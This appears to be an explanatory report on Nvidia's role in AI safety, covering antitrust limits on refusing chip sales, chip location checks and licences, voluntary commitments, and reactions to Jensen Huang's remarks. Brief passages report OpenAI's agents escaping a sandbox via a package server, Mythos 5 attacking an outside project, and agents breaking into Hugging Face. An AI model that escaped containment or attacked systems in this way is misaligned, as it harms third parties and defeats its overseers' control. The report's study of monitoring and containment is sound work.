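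Threatening to refuse a sale may be more effective than refusing it. A lab that has raised money on a promise of rapid growth would struggle to tell its investors that it will have only 64 percent of the planned compute. The conversation Huang wants to have first could therefore achieve a good deal, provided the lab believes he would refuse to sell.

### The law on refusing alone

American law usually lets a company choose its customers. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) describes the default rule that a firm may refuse to deal even with a rival, as long as it decides alone. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bars a dominant firm from monopolizing a market by refusing to deal with rivals.

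It could take a trial just to decide whether Nvidia is dominant enough to count as a monopoly. In 1945 Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent of a market was enough for a monopoly but that 60 or 64 percent was doubtful. Nvidia's share is in the doubtful range when measured by computing power and well above it when measured by sales.

The leading case on refusals is about skiing. A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, withdrew from a joint pass with the fourth and then wouldn't let its smaller rival buy its lift tickets. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it, because a jury could conclude that it had given up short-term profit to hurt a competitor. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, applies this case to compute suppliers, using three conditions that a later court set out in a case against Facebook:

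- The two companies must have had earlier dealings that were voluntary and presumably profitable.
- The seller must still supply the same product to similar customers.
- The seller must be giving up short-term profit for an anticompetitive end, and not for a valid business purpose.

Nvidia would probably win if a lab it had supplied for years sued over a refusal to sell. The lab would easily meet the conditions about earlier dealings and other customers, but it would have trouble with the one about profit and purpose. In a shortage, Nvidia would sell the chips to someone else and give up very little profit. Safety is also at least a conceivable reason for refusing, and Slawson thinks any conceivable alternative reason may be enough to clear a defendant under the Facebook test. The lab would also have to show that it is Nvidia's rival, which it could try to do by pointing to the Nemotron models.

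Nvidia's investments in AI labs would still make it awkward to withhold chips from an unsafe customer. Shishene Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI partnerships, argues that Nvidia has an incentive to favour the labs it partly owns when chips are scarce, although no public evidence suggests it has done so. If Nvidia refused to supply any other lab, that lab would say safety was a pretext. Nvidia could answer this more easily if it had published its criteria beforehand and also applied them to the labs it partly owns, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

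Some remedies for this sort of favouritism would also make it harder for a supplier to refuse an unsafe customer. Slawson proposes "compute neutrality", which would require suppliers to sell compute on commercial grounds and bar them from favouring some AI developers over others. Unless such a law made an exception for safety, it could forbid what Huang said he would do.

### The law on refusing together

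A joint refusal by all the suppliers would have more effect, as the table shows, but it would be legally much riskier. The Sherman Act also forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a formal pause agreed by AI labs could count as a limit on output and be illegal per se.

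A closer precedent for chip suppliers is a 1961 Supreme Court case. An industry association that tested gas burners for safety twice refused to approve one made by Radiant Burners, and gas companies belonging to the association then refused to supply gas for it. Radiant Burners alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. The Court let the lawsuit go ahead without considering whether the burner was safe. Judges have since become more willing to hear justifications for industry standards, but chip companies that jointly cut off a lab because it failed a safety evaluation would be acting very much like the gas companies.

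Felstead finds that the risk is low when each lab decides for itself to pause, higher when each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, and highest when the labs sign a formal agreement with one another. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties, are also good evidence that an agreement exists. Even a company that expected to win might not want years of litigation with the possibility of triple damages.

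A government order is the safest basis for a joint refusal to supply a customer, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Export controls give Nvidia this protection when it stops shipments under them, but no comparable order exists for unsafe development.

The lawsuit over the September slowdown proposals shows how little it can take to get sued. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued in federal court in California on September 18 on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it came out. They also trace the alleged coordination to the employees' statement in July.

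The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone or asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before beginning. Huamani also quotes Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

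The case may well fail. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and several people praising the same essay may not be enough. The plaintiffs did not sue any specialist chip company, and Huang's statement in October was about what Nvidia would do alone. But if Lisa Su had announced the same day that AMD would cut off the same customers, a lawyer could have brought much the same complaint against both companies.

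### Checking where a chip is

Refusing further sales doesn't affect chips already sold, so some researchers want to build checks into the chips themselves. Two publications in early 2024 did much to develop the idea. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that advanced chips should need renewable operating licences. It argued that much of the necessary technology already existed. A paper on computing power and AI governance, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explained that governments might find compute easier to regulate than data or algorithms because chips are countable physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. It also warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

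The check closest to widespread use is location verification, which some bills in Congress would require. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which reduces the maximum distance to about 1,000 kilometres.

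For example, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could be in Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. Even light would need 17 milliseconds for that round trip. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot speed up the reply to make the chip seem closer.

Measurements from several servers narrow down the area. Cables take detours and busy networks add delays, so the time doesn't convert exactly into a distance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using past measurements from each server to estimate the most likely location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* (2025) rates this kind of tracking as highly feasible within two to four years, though not very precise. It is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to find a building.

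*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that engineers have since built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and that manufacturers could add the feature to existing chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. Nvidia has been developing its own version, which customers install themselves. It estimates location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. TechInformed reports that Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips.

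The method works only if the key stays secret. Anyone who extracted the key from a chip could put it in a computer in Malaysia, which would respond promptly while the chip was running in China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends stronger physical protection for the key. It also describes a more private arrangement, in which the chip measures its own distance from the server and reports only that it is in a permitted area. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores how to recognise a processor by its own characteristics.

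None of this would reveal an unsafe lab, because a reckless developer in San Francisco would pass the location check every time.

### Signed reports and expiring licences

A chip can also report what it is and what firmware it runs, which engineers call attestation. Nvidia says that in Fleet Intelligence, a program on the customer's machine collects measurements from the chip, which the chip signs with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. The program sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the values for genuine, unaltered firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check repeats every day or whenever the customer asks.

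Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it doesn't cover the many older H100s still in use. Passing attestation shows that nobody has tampered with the chip's firmware. Without that assurance, nobody could trust the chip's other reports, such as a count of the calculations it has done. But a pass doesn't show whether the model running on the chip is dangerous.

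Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as optional software to help data centre operators keep their equipment running. Less than a year later, registration was a condition of partnership in Southeast Asia. A supplier can evidently make its customers accept monitoring without a new law, at least when its government or theirs is already pressing for it.

A licence that expires would give the supplier, or a regulator, much more power than a report would. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a signed licence with a budget and an expiry date. The chip checks the signature without contacting anyone and counts down the budget as it works. When the budget or the time runs out, the chip stops until the owner installs a new licence.

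The budget has to be in units that the chip can measure, such as calculations or running time. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second would use up a budget of 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 30 days of continuous work. A licence can't restrict a chip to safe models, because the chip can't measure safety. Someone has to decide whether the lab should get a renewal, based on the same sort of evidence that would justify refusing to sell.

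Licences would nonetheless make a refusal much more effective. If the lab in the earlier example had 100 units on 90-day licences, a refusal to renew them would leave it with no compute within three months. This would apply to rented chips too, without the cloud operator having to remove any customer.

Current chips are probably not secure enough to enforce a licence requirement, because an owner might reinstall old firmware that predates it. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* says that protection is likely too weak and suggests that a solution may require new chips.

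A more ambitious design, called flexHEG, would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip's activity. A developer could then prove that it had kept to an agreed limit on training without revealing how it built its model, which is the aim set out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). The design was still a concept in June 2025, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which recommends working on simpler measures at the same time. These include licences and "fixed sets", which limit how many chips can work together at high speed.

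### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia has strongly opposed any feature that would let someone else turn its chips off. In August 2025 David Reber, its chief security officer, published an essay arguing that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and a back door is a hidden way past the owner's controls. Reber argued that either one would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 designed to let the government read people's messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and few people wanted to buy it.

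Hospitals, banks and power companies increasingly depend on these processors, so a criminal who stole the means to disable them could do enormous damage. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers have a reason not to buy a chip that Washington could switch off. Shortly before the essay appeared, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain possible security risks in the chips it sold there. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* also mentions the regulator's questions.

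Nvidia told CNBC that there is "no kill switch" in its monitoring service, according to Vietnam Star. Converge Digest reports that Nvidia also said the service cannot change a chip's settings or behaviour.

Supporters of hardware checks reply that most don't need a kill switch. Location verification and signed reports only provide information, and a government that is concerned by what it learns can investigate or stop further sales. This is a good but partial reply, and Nvidia's own product supports it. The company sells monitoring that Reber's essay might seem to rule out, although he distinguished optional software that the owner controls from features that a manufacturer builds into the hardware.

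Licences are harder to defend because they can stop a chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* argued that licences need neither secret surveillance nor back doors. An offline licence doesn't require the chip to accept a shutdown command from outside. A thief who stole the signing key could issue extra licences, which would defeat the control but would not switch anyone's chips off. Nvidia's customers also already rely on it to guard its firmware signing keys, which could do great harm in the wrong hands.

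These replies address most of the hacking problem but not the question of trust, because whoever signs the licences can still shut a customer down by declining to sign the next one. Several organisations or countries could share the key so that none of them could refuse alone, but they would then have to agree before acting against a dangerous lab. If only Nvidia's chips needed licences, buyers who wanted to avoid licensing would go to AMD or a Chinese manufacturer, so every major supplier would have to adopt it at about the same time. Because of American antitrust law, the suppliers would be wise to wait for a government to order this.

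## What have chip companies committed themselves to?

Huang made his promise to cut off a reckless customer in an interview, and nobody could hold Nvidia to it. Chip companies have also made several written commitments on AI safety since 2023. Nvidia has joined more of them than any other specialist chip company, but nearly always as a developer of AI models.

| Commitment | Chip companies that joined | Main promise | Deadline | Enforcement |
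|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments (second round, September 2023) | Nvidia | Test models before release, guard them against theft, report their limits | None | None of its own |
| US AI Safety Institute Consortium (February 2024) | Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm and others | Help the government develop guidance on testing | None | None |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Samsung, and later Nvidia | Set limits on risk and stop work on a model that exceeds them | Publish a framework by February 2025 | None |
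| EU code of practice (July 2025) | No specialist chip company among the early signatories | Assess and reduce serious risks from models | Set by the AI Act | Fines under the AI Act |
| The Accord (September 2026) | Nvidia | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | None announced |
| UK research pledge (October 2026) | Nvidia | Compute worth $250 million | Five years | None announced |

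Google and Amazon also design chips, but they joined the earlier agreements as AI developers and cloud operators.

### Promises made before 2026

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Nvidia joined that September with Adobe, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. The companies promised, among other things, to let people inside and outside the company test a model before its release, but none of the promises concerned the sale of chips.

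The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Later that year, Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded all 16 companies that had signed, using only what each had made public. The average score was a little over half of the available marks, and 11 of the 16 scored zero for protecting their model weights. Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy more than neglect, since companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, but measures a company keeps secret can't reassure anyone outside it that it has kept its promise.

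Nvidia and Intel were among the more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations that joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium when the government set it up. Members agreed to help develop methods for testing AI, but membership did not oblige Nvidia or Intel to change any product.

The commitments from the AI summit in Seoul are the strictest that Nvidia has accepted. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reports that companies agreed to assess the risks of their models before training, during training and at release. They also agreed to say in advance which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Samsung Electronics was one of the original 16 signatories, and Nvidia joined later. AMD, Intel, TSMC and SK Hynix did not sign.

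When Huang was telling audiences in September 2026 to hold back unready products, his company had already promised in writing to stop building a model that was too dangerous. That promise goes further than the hold-back rule because it covers development.

Nvidia published its framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, in 2025. Under it, Nvidia grades the risk of each model, and higher grades require a more thorough assessment and more senior approval. At the highest grade, a committee such as Nvidia's own AI ethics committee gives the approval. Nvidia therefore defines the grades, assigns them and decides how to respond to them, a weakness that the labs' frameworks largely share.

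Nvidia was not among the signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI when the European Commission published the list in August 2025. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed, and Meta had refused. The code describes one way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act if they offer such models in the EU, and fines for breaking it can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The code's duties apply to whoever provides the model, so they don't cover AMD or Nvidia as sellers of the processors used to train it.

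### What the Accord says

Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for Nvidia on September 29, 2026. The other five signatories were the chief executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI. The accord starts from the idea that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

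It then sets out four layers of safeguards, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in detail:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the company should also ensure that its models don't hack into systems.
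- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The Accord covers training, the period in which OpenAI's agents escaped. An internal team assigned to check that monitoring was on might well have noticed that OpenAI had left it off for those evaluations.

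The team's authority is less clear. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes it as "empowered", which could mean it has a lot of authority or almost none. The team's stated job is to check controls and follow up on problems, which falls short of the power to block a launch.

Deutscher points out that the six companies had already adopted several of these practices. The Accord may therefore change less than its list of duties suggests, at least at the labs with established safety teams.

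Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI, and Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission.

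That commission is probably the agency best placed to enforce a voluntary promise. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and advertising a safeguard that doesn't exist may count as deception. But the commission would have to show that the company's statement was false, which is hard with a phrase like "robust internal controls" and much easier with a false claim to have hired an auditor.

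### Which duties apply to Nvidia?

According to Mascellino, the Accord addresses "companies training and deploying frontier models". Nvidia trains and deploys models, but they may not be frontier models. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, has 550 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* reports that it scored 47.7 on a general index of ability, while Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, scored 53.9.

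Another way to draw the line is by the amount of compute used in training. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. If a tenth of Nemotron's parameters (about 55 billion) are active at a time and Nvidia trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (5.5 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or about 10<sup>25</sup>, a tenth of California's threshold. Both inputs are assumptions, but their product would have to be about ten times larger for Nemotron to reach the threshold.

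So Nvidia could argue that the four layers don't strictly apply to it. That would be awkward for a signatory, and Nvidia seems to accept that they do apply, since in December it agreed to the same deadlines as the labs.

Even then, Nvidia can only partly comply. The controls are supposed to monitor models during deployment, but Nvidia can monitor only the copies of Nemotron that it runs itself.

The four layers apply to a company's own models, so Nvidia made no commitments about selling chips, which brings in nearly all of its revenue. It could satisfy all four while supplying a lab that had no controls, no auditor and no board committee. The Accord doesn't require signatories to ask about their customers' safety practices, report worrying ones or limit anyone's compute.

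Lisa Su of AMD also attended the White House meeting, but AMD didn't sign, and it is unclear whether anyone asked it to. AMD publishes only a few small models, none near the frontier, so its signature would have changed little. A commitment about customers would have mattered more, because AMD supplies several of the same buyers as Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon both develop AI models, but *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had people at the lunch and didn't sign either.

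### The December deadlines

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027.

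The date for the board committee's meeting is less firm. Each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by January 31 to review the company's compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls the auditors will assess, which is a slightly odd order. An auditor hired in December could help to write better standards, but would then be judging its own work. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could end up with a different minimum.

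Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing, and *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that the Accord doesn't name any auditors. Few organisations can examine a frontier model properly, and six companies will be looking for them in the same four weeks. Deutscher mentions one existing audit framework, from a startup called AIUC, but the companies are free to choose another.

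Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, after the company signed the commitment but before the first deadline, so his successors are now responsible for meeting the dates. The whole company made the commitment, not just Huang, but "morally binding" carries less weight when the person who signed has left.

### The Open Agent Safety Platform

On September 28, the day before the Accord, Nvidia launched software for keeping AI agents within limits. It is meant to address what Nvidia calls agent drift, in which an agent departs from its instructions because they were ambiguous, a tool was missing or the task ran long. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) explains Nvidia's reasoning that an agent's safety can't depend only on the model following instructions. The platform therefore puts the controls outside the agent's environment, where the agent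 can't change or bypass them.

An organisation first decides what an agent may access, such as particular tools, data and networks. Nvidia's platform enforces those limits while the agent works and can immediately quarantine an agent that breaks one, according to Kitson (2026) in *Nvidia introduces new safety platform for autonomous AI agents*. The platform runs on a range of hardware and software. It also combines these controls with monitoring in the hardware, according to Mascellino (2026) in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*.

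The design addresses the right weakness, which is reliance on the model's cooperation. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project despite writing in its own notes that it shouldn't, and a barrier that worked without its cooperation could have stopped the malicious code from leaving. But OpenAI's agents were already behind a barrier in July and got out through the package server. An outside control would have helped there only if OpenAI had applied it to the server as well as the agents.

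More than 100 organisations back the platform, including model providers, infrastructure vendors, energy providers and other chip companies. But an organisation can back the platform without using it, so the number is little indication of how many agents run under its controls. Nvidia has also not made the software a condition of buying its chips, so labs can buy them without using it.

The Accord commits Nvidia to having a team that looks for faults in its own models and gets them fixed, even if that delays a release. This is separate from the team Nvidia is building to sell containment to customers. The same engineers could do both jobs, but they would then have less reason to report that an Nvidia model had escaped from an Nvidia sandbox.

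### Compute for British researchers

In London on October 14, Huang announced that Nvidia would give AI safety researchers in Britain computing capacity worth $250 million. The support is capacity, not money, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) makes clear. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that researchers will get about $50 million worth a year for five years through Nvidia's British cloud partners. They are to use it partly to test autonomous agents and find ways to reduce the risks, according to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), which also names AISI in connection with the plan.

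Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter averaged about $53 million an hour, counting nights and weekends, so each year's donation is slightly less than one hour of revenue.

The donation is worth much more to its recipients. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $50 million pays for 20 million hours, enough to run about 2,300 of the chips for a year. Isambard-AI, a large public AI supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 similar Nvidia chips. University groups studying AI safety often struggle to get a few dozen, so the donation could let them run experiments they otherwise couldn't.

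The cost to Nvidia is harder to work out. If Nvidia pays the cloud companies the full rental price, it spends the whole $250 million, though some of the money may return as orders for chips. If it supplies them with hardware and counts that at its selling price, making the hardware costs Nvidia only about a quarter of that price.

It is not yet clear who will choose the projects. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) names Oxford, University College London and Imperial College among the beneficiaries but says the split among the labs was still to come. The choice matters because some safety research suits Nvidia better than the rest. Work on containing agents could improve a product it sells, while research on chips that stop working when their licence expires could lead to rules it has opposed. A panel of researchers with no ties to Nvidia could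 fund both on merit, and Nvidia could settle the question by saying it will have no vote.

AISI tests models from labs that Nvidia partly owns, so a regular supply of free compute from Nvidia would also create a conflict of interest. The conflict is manageable, but AISI would need to take some care.

### What could an outsider check?

Nvidia's own models are the easiest thing to check. Anyone with enough hardware can download Nemotron, test it for dangerous abilities and compare the results with what Nvidia reported. Outsiders can't do that with OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models unless the company grants access, so they could catch Nvidia breaking its Seoul commitments more easily than they could catch most other signatories.

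The UK donation should also be fairly easy to track. The universities will know how many hours they received, and they could publish the figures and the rules for choosing projects. Outside engineers can attack the agent safety platform and report whether its barriers hold, but they can't see how a lab has set it up.

The roadmap due on December 31 is the only item in the Accord that the companies specifically agreed to announce. A company could form a team and hire an auditor without naming either, and outsiders would have to trust the company or wait for a leak. The board committee may be easier to check, because listed American companies describe their committees in a document they send to shareholders each year, and Nvidia could say there how often the committee met.

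It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether the controls work. The auditor reports to the board committee, and neither the Accord nor its deadlines require the company to publish the findings. By contrast, a listed company's financial auditor signs a public opinion on its accounts, using standards the company didn't write, and a separate regulator inspects the auditor's work. Nvidia could partly match this on its own by naming its auditor and publishing the conclusions, with any security details removed.

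## How have the statements been received?

Hardly anyone objected to Huang's advice to hold back an unready product. The leading labs had already promised something stricter at Seoul in 2024, and some of his best-known critics want companies to hold back much earlier than he advises. In October 2025, for example, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it.

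Critics objected much more to the way Huang dismissed the danger, especially to his "0% chance" and his attack on Hinton.

### Hinton's reply

Speaking to Klein about Hinton, Huang said, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang also said that predictions of doom "are hurtful", according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026).

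Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, answered in an interview The Guardian published on October 13. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If someone told you a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

The bus comparison depends on Hinton's 10 percent figure, which Huang disputes, but the figure only has to be roughly right. Even if it is ten times too high, the chance of a crash is 1 percent, and most people still wouldn't board the bus.

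Hinton had said in September that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, though 10 percent didn't seem unreasonable to him, according to the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (2026). So he and Huang agree that the number has no scientific method behind it. But Huang thinks people should stop making such predictions, while Hinton thinks the uncertainty is a reason for caution because, as he told The Guardian, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance."

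Their numbers also cover different periods. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent over the coming decades, while Huang's estimate of zero covers only the period to 2030. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over 30 years would come to about 1.5 percent by the end of 2030. Someone who expects most of the risk to come later could put the chance before 2030 near zero and still agree with Hinton.

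Huang's claim that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong is false. Hinton argued for decades that neural networks would work, when most of his colleagues doubted it. In 2012 he and two students proved the point with an image-recognition program trained on two Nvidia gaming cards. That result did a lot to turn Nvidia into an AI company.

Huang has a better case on Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. AI is now common in radiology, but there is still a shortage of radiologists, and Hinton has admitted that he gave too much weight to image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*. The shortage would be worse if medical schools had taken his advice, which supports Huang's point that alarm can itself do harm.

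Hinton answered the charge of irresponsibility again in November. He said that researchers who believe AI threatens humanity but keep quiet are the irresponsible ones, according to the 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese newspaper.

### Other researchers

On the day Hinton's interview appeared, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter. They called for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and record containment failures, according to Constantin. Huang also told Klein that containment was the main problem and that labs without it would have to close, but he left it to each lab to decide whether it had lost control. An international body could set a common test and report publicly when a lab had failed it.

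Bengio doesn't seem to have answered Huang by name. In late November he was still warning about the dangers of AI, as reported in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

Zvi Mowshowitz had criticised Huang in April, months before the September remarks. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he went through the interview almost point by point and called Huang an "unreliable narrator" who was promoting his own business. He recommended "bounded distrust", which means working out which falsehoods a biased speaker would and wouldn't tell, rather than simply ignoring the speaker. Mowshowitz thought that Huang, unlike Elon Musk, had traditionally kept within such limits, but he also accused Huang of making self-serving arguments that were obvious nonsense.

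Some researchers share parts of Huang's view, and several did so before he became prominent in the debate. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismissed talk of AI threatening humanity as "complete B.S." in 2024. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, argued that year that estimates of the probability of extinction were too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that society can manage AI much as it has managed other powerful technologies. Their work is probably the most careful version of the position that Huang takes in interviews. But because they consider extinction estimates unreliable, their work supports Huang's figure of 0 percent no more than Hinton's 10 percent.

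### The labs

Huang's statements in September contrasted with those of the AI labs. On September 6, he announced on X that artificial general intelligence had arrived and credited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that later that month, while Huang was calling the fears a distraction, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about AI's risks to humanity.

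Anthropic answered Huang directly in 2025, after he said Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports that the company denied ever claiming this. Amodei later called the accusation an outrageous lie. The chief scientist's appeal and the UN warning were not replies to Huang.

The labs also treat uncertainty differently from Huang. They publish estimates of risk, and Dina points out that none of them uses a probability of zero. They also set thresholds for dangerous abilities, which a company would not need if it believed the risk was zero.

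Huang in turn questioned the labs' motives, telling CBS that claims about the end of the world made no sense to him coming from the people building the technology, so they must have "ulterior reasons". Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, interprets this as aimed at leaders such as Altman and Amodei. Huang also said he didn't know what the motives were, which makes the accusation hard to answer. The labs may instead believe what they say and keep building because they expect rivals to build the technology anyway. More than 1,300 lab employees had described roughly that pressure in the "Pacing the Frontier" statement.

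### Who welcomed the remarks?

President Trump was Huang's most powerful supporter. Besides calling him on stage, Trump posted in September that the idea of AI conquering the world or wiping out humanity was "a HOAX", along with "all other things bad", Hong reports. In July, Huang had been just as dismissive of the idea that AI could end humanity, but not of every other danger, and he called safety "paramount". Trump was inconsistent, because before the end of September he got six companies to sign a list of safeguards against dangers he had just called a hoax.

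David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In July 2026, Huang similarly suggested that some companies talk about safety because they want rules that favour them. Sacks also helped to start the All-In podcast, whose conference audience was friendly to Huang and Trump.

Axios describes Huang's comments on AI as highly influential among investors, though investors may follow his comments without agreeing with them. Few well-known investors seem to have publicly defended his September remarks in any detail, and the movements in chip shares that month are too hard to interpret to show whether investors agreed with him.

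Supporters who give reasons tend to like Huang's attitude to engineering. 冷眸's Chinese write-up of the Klein interview argues that Huang doesn't deny the risks but objects to making them mysterious. Huang keeps returning to sealed test environments, verification and release procedures. He told Klein that an agent has no willpower, "only electrical power", and that engineers have talked for decades about "spawning" and "killing" processes on a computer without anyone thinking the processes were alive.

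This is a useful warning against reading too much into the word "agent", but it is less reassuring about the agents themselves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so whether or not they had a will, and the engineers running them did not expect it.

Others support Huang's insistence that each company answer for its own conduct. The four subscribers suing the labs over the alleged slowdown agreement take a similar position. They accept that a company may slow down alone, but not that competitors may agree to do it together. According to 冷眸, Huang also backed independent safety audits in the Klein interview and compared them with audits in finance. When Klein asked what would happen if Nvidia lost control of its technology, Huang promised to shut the company down. Outside audits are close to the first step of Amodei's plan, so Huang and Amodei are closer on this point than most of the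 coverage suggested.

### Critics in Washington

Republicans and Democrats in Congress had questioned Huang's objectivity about selling chips to China before he became known for his views on safety. In December 2025 he met Republican senators to discuss export controls, and John Kennedy of Louisiana told reporters afterwards that Huang was not the person to ask for objective advice on the subject. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted him to testify in public.

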